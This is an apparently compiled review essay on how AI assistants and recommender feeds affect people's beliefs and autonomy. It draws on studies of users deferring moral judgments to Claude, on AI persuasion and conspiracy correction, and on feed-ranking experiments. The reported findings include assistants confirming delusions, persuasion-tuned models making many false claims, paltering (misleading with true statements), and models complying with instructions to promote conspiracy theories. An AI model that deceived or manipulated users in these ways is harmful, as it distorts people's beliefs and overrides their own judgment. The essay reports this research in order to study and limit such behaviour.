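Fractions problems have right answers, but many of the questions people bring to AI assistants are about what they should value or how they should treat others. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people were letting an assistant make these judgments for them, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI models classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read users' private messages.

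The researchers regard a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead to any of these. This can happen when an assistant confirms a user's delusion, or when the user lets it make moral judgments for her or decisions that depend on her values. For example, some users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel with a partner, and accepted the assistant's verdict that the partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Others asked it to write romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

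Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 such cases daily. Severe delegation of value judgments and severe delegation of actions were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. People therefore seem to delegate their values mostly when they have the most personal interest in the answer.

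In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regretting a message the assistant had drafted. But it stayed above average when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

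An interaction can have disempowerment potential without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues observe that a patient's relationship with a doctor also has this potential, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. They do not regard deference as harmful in itself. A user who asks Claude whether to forgive her sister may compare its answer with her own view and reject it, or she may already have decided and want reassurance. The transcript seldom shows which, because it doesn't record her values or what she does next.

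The researchers found signs of actual belief distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. They think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Measurement error could also make the estimates of potential distortion too high or too low. In a validation test, over 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A rating could therefore pass this test while confusing "mild" with "moderate", the boundary the researchers used for flagging a conversation. The data from user ratings is also limited because users choose which conversations to rate and never see a less directive answer for comparison.

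### Design remedies

An assistant could offer hints before answers. The results for hint-seekers are only suggestive, but Liu and colleagues cite a better test by Hamsa Bastani and others, in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Access to the ordinary assistant made students do worse later when they worked without it, while a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this harm. Hints suit someone who wants to learn, but they would annoy a user who only needs the answer. Liu and colleagues expect such features to help only a little, because users will always be able to get a direct answer somewhere.

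Another proposal is for the assistant to ask for the user's own view before giving a verdict. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested a version of this with a fact-checking assistant and 961 participants. One group explored evidence with the assistant, which invited a provisional judgment after each step and left the verdict to them. Another group received a verdict with sources. Both groups then judged about 84% of claims correctly, compared with 59% in a control group that read unrelated news. Ten days later, all three groups judged new claims without the assistant. The group that had formed its own judgments got 59% right, and the other two groups each got 61%.

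So asking for people's judgments did not teach them to check facts on their own. However, the assistant asked only after presenting some evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people committed to a view before seeing any. A fourth group, which had checked the original claims without the assistant, scored 77% on the new ones. This is weaker support for unaided practice than it appears, because Churina and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been more diligent.

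Shaw and Nave's third experiment provides some support for giving users feedback on errors, but it tested feedback only together with payments. Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the payments and saw smaller changes. Feedback may therefore have caused much of the change in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but the tasks were too different to be sure. An assistant also can't tell users that it has just made a mistake unless something else has caught it. Buijsman and colleagues propose warning users when a case is unlike a system's training data, because the system is then less reliable. They acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking, and report that popular techniques for explaining an AI's output have not helped users reject its mistakes.

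They put more weight on giving people and AI separate jobs, because people are poor at supervising a system that seldom fails. In a breast-screening study they describe, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and patients had further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists did, and took less work. The radiologist also stays in practice and forms her judgment independently of the AI. The arrangement is harder to copy in a conversation with an AI assistant, where the user normally asks because she has not worked out an answer.

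The most ambitious remedy is to train assistants for users' long-term benefit instead of their immediate approval. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which responses people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering responses. For each prompt, they generated up to 32 responses and picked the one the model scored highest. Choosing responses this way did not substantially raise or lower the share that were disempowering.

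Sharma and colleagues propose training on long-term outcomes but have not tested it. A developer could, for example, ask users some weeks later whether they still stand by a decision. The low ratings from people who regretted their actions suggest that this would reveal harms that immediate ratings miss. It would work less well for false beliefs, since people who still hold them would probably remain satisfied. The developer would then have to judge which beliefs were false, which is feasible for a claim about vaccines but much harder for a claim about whether someone's partner loves her.

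## How persuasive AI and recommender systems steer belief, and proposed limits

An assistant or a news feed can also steer people who think for themselves. Not all steering is objectionable. A man who shows his friend a timetable so that she catches the last bus changes her belief by giving her a reason she can check. He bypasses her judgment if he lies about the time (deception), hides the cheaper of two bus companies because the other one pays him (hidden selection), or plays on her fear of the dark to get her into a taxi (exploiting a weakness).

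One rough test is whether the influence would still work if the person being persuaded knew what the persuader was doing. This settles the bus cases but leaves others in dispute. For example, a persuader, including a language model, can give reasons faster than anyone could check them, or choose only true statements that together suggest a false conclusion.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved opinions by 9.4 points relative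 to a control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Giving the models personal information about each person added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, despite the common fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments. Size mattered more, as the researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in training adds 1.6 points. Later training could matter even more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equally large differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

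The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Instructions to use moral reframing or deep canvassing, a technique human campaigners use in long personal conversations, moved opinions less than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

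Accuracy fell, however. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to give facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

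Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set newer models against 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their advantage over the debaters, who had since been coached, disappeared. Models also beat professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, increasing donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

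Without these limits, the models made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation of around 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Nobody could look up claims at that rate, and participants seemed largely unable to tell the true ones from the false. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

Participants may well have weighed the models' arguments, but they had to take the premises on trust. Attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, and the models' influence did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The decay is somewhat reassuring about single conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues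 leave open whether repeated ones would sustain the effect.

### Correcting false beliefs and creating them

AI persuasion can also correct mistakes. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why AI can change people's minds by removing possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, framed the exchange as a debate, or told the model to inform instead of persuade. It also persisted when they halved the length of the replies or used a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade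 without facts or arguments. This is good evidence that AI can change minds while respecting people's judgment, because the effect depended on facts and arguments and persisted even when participants knew the AI's purpose.

Facts are scarce just after a shocking event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with the model lowered belief in participants' own theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points more than a list of known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution. Urging caution can be legitimate too, since missing information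 is not evidence of a cover-up. The conversations also made participants less suspicious about a later, second attempt on Trump, but not about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

Conversations with AI can also spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

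| Model | Told to argue against the theory | Told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

Without the accuracy instruction, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, participants even rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them. They were more careful about what they would tell others. Arguments against a theory greatly reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it had much less effect.

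The accuracy instruction cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points. Checking each claim separately is therefore not enough to tell whether an argument respects someone's judgment, because it may deceive by omission.

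People can recover from being misled if someone tells them. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants in the first experiment believed the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. But few people outside an experiment would get a correction so quickly.

Correcting people's false beliefs may not prepare them for the next falsehood. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge real and fake news items over a month. Discussing items with an assistant improved their accuracy by 21%, but by the fourth week they did 15.3% worse on new items without help than they had at the start. Since everyone used the assistant, the decline might have had another cause, such as boredom.

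### What feed experiments can show

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks what a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed. It can steer people without making any argument, and they rarely know what it has left out.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, that moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and polarization did not change significantly. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook users' feeds. This reduced the political news they saw but again did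 not change their attitudes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of switching ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching ranking off had no detectable effect on political views, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size.

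The likely explanation is that ranking changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts from political activists and fewer from news outlets, and it favoured conservative content. Some users who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, so those activists' posts still appear if the users switch back to a chronological feed.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose actively, and people who make that choice might react differently to ranking. The results held after adjustment for age, education and other background characteristics, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality. Ranking did not affect party identification or hostility towards the other party.

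In the Meta experiment, a few months without ranking did little to change the attitudes of people already used to it. The experiment can't show how ranking affected them when they first encountered it, because those effects could have lasted after ranking was removed. An experiment on a sample of users also misses effects that reach everyone. If newspapers write headlines to rank well, people on chronological feeds see those headlines too. Other effects may be too small to detect.

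Meta's ranking was also unusual at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its feed after the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. University College Dublin, where one of them works, says there were 63 changes, starting around the beginning of November. The finding that the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content may therefore not apply to Facebook's usual algorithm.

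### Proposed limits

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) worries mainly about hidden selection. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without removing any, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable, because people always encounter their options in some form. Koralus replies that this form need not be designed, just as many streets in old cities grew up without a plan.

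He thinks AI makes nudging more dangerous because nudges could affect almost every decision and differ from person to person. If one shopper sees a sugar warning and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to discuss or object to. Central guidance could also stop people from learning by trying different things, so nobody would find out when the guidance was wrong.

Koralus wants AI agents to question users as a good philosophy tutor would. In his view, a changed belief is still a person's own if the influence that changed it helps them reach judgments that would hold up under a suitable range of further questions. Suppose a hurried customer usually orders fish from a good restaurant nearby, but a delivery app's "most popular" banner makes her afraid of missing out. She would probably reject that fear as a reason for choosing a meal if she thought about it. An agent could ask what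 she wants from the meal before showing her what other people have ordered.

Koralus's proposal could help against hidden selection and the exploitation of impulses, but it has not been tested. He admits that manipulators can ask questions too, so he requires the agent itself to seek the truth, but users would have difficulty verifying that it does. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs suggest that such an agent would correct few mistakes unless it supplied facts as well as questions.

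In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that pursue and spread knowledge without constant human input, such as automated scientists or journalists. They want such agents to demonstrate competence, be falsifiable (presumably so that others can expose their errors), and show intellectual virtues. They also call for technical records of where information comes from and for "knowledge sanctuaries" that protect people's resilience. Their framework addresses deception and hidden selection throughout a chain of agents, which a personal tutor could not do. But it is an untested roadmap, and a record of sources would not reveal what an agent had left out.

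AI companies have their own rules on how their models may influence users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence beliefs through evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views and should encourage independent thinking. The constitution includes a version of the disclosure test: if Claude would not be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid its assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively.

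As written, these rules cover deception, hidden selection and exploiting weakness, but they help only if models follow them. In a partial test of this, Costello and colleagues told several models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote them in 97% of conversations, and 41% of its claims were false. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21%, and belief fell by 14 points despite its instructions. Even if a model that complied was only playing a role, the participants didn't know that. Later models may behave differently.

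Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would probably still allow a chatbot that shifts voters' opinions on rail fares by making a large number of mostly accurate claims.

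Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep such a feed once they had chosen it, instead of switching them back to a profiled one. Meta said it would appeal.

The feed experiments indirectly test this right and suggest that it has limits. X users who turned ranking off kept their views and most of their existing contacts, so the option may do more for people who use it from the start. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* concludes from the Meta experiments that a feed without ranking is not necessarily better, since chronological feeds showed people more untrustworthy content.

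### Can protecting autonomy be paternalistic?

All these proposals let somebody else decide how people may be influenced. Someone may want a one-sided case for a policy, or enjoy her personalised feed. An assistant that responds to her request with questions nudges her towards reflection and treats her as a pupil, though she never asked to be taught. Whoever enforces a rule about accuracy must also judge which conspiracy theories are false, when some are true.

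This objection is much weaker if the limits apply to the persuader rather than the person being persuaded. A ban on deceiving her takes away none of her options. She can still ask for a one-sided case, which doesn't deceive her because she knows it is one-sided, and she can turn down the offer of a feed without profiling. An assistant that asks her questions would be paternalistic if she couldn't switch them off, but Koralus wants users to control their own agents.

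Defaults are harder to defend in this way. Sunstein is right that someone often has to choose a default, and many people will keep it. Most participants in the X experiment had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. Making the setting visible and easy to change leaves the final decision to users, but it does not make the default neutral.

Rules about accuracy still require someone to judge what is true. But a developer who wants to correct false beliefs can have the assistant provide evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to inform people rather than persuade them did not substantially weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs.
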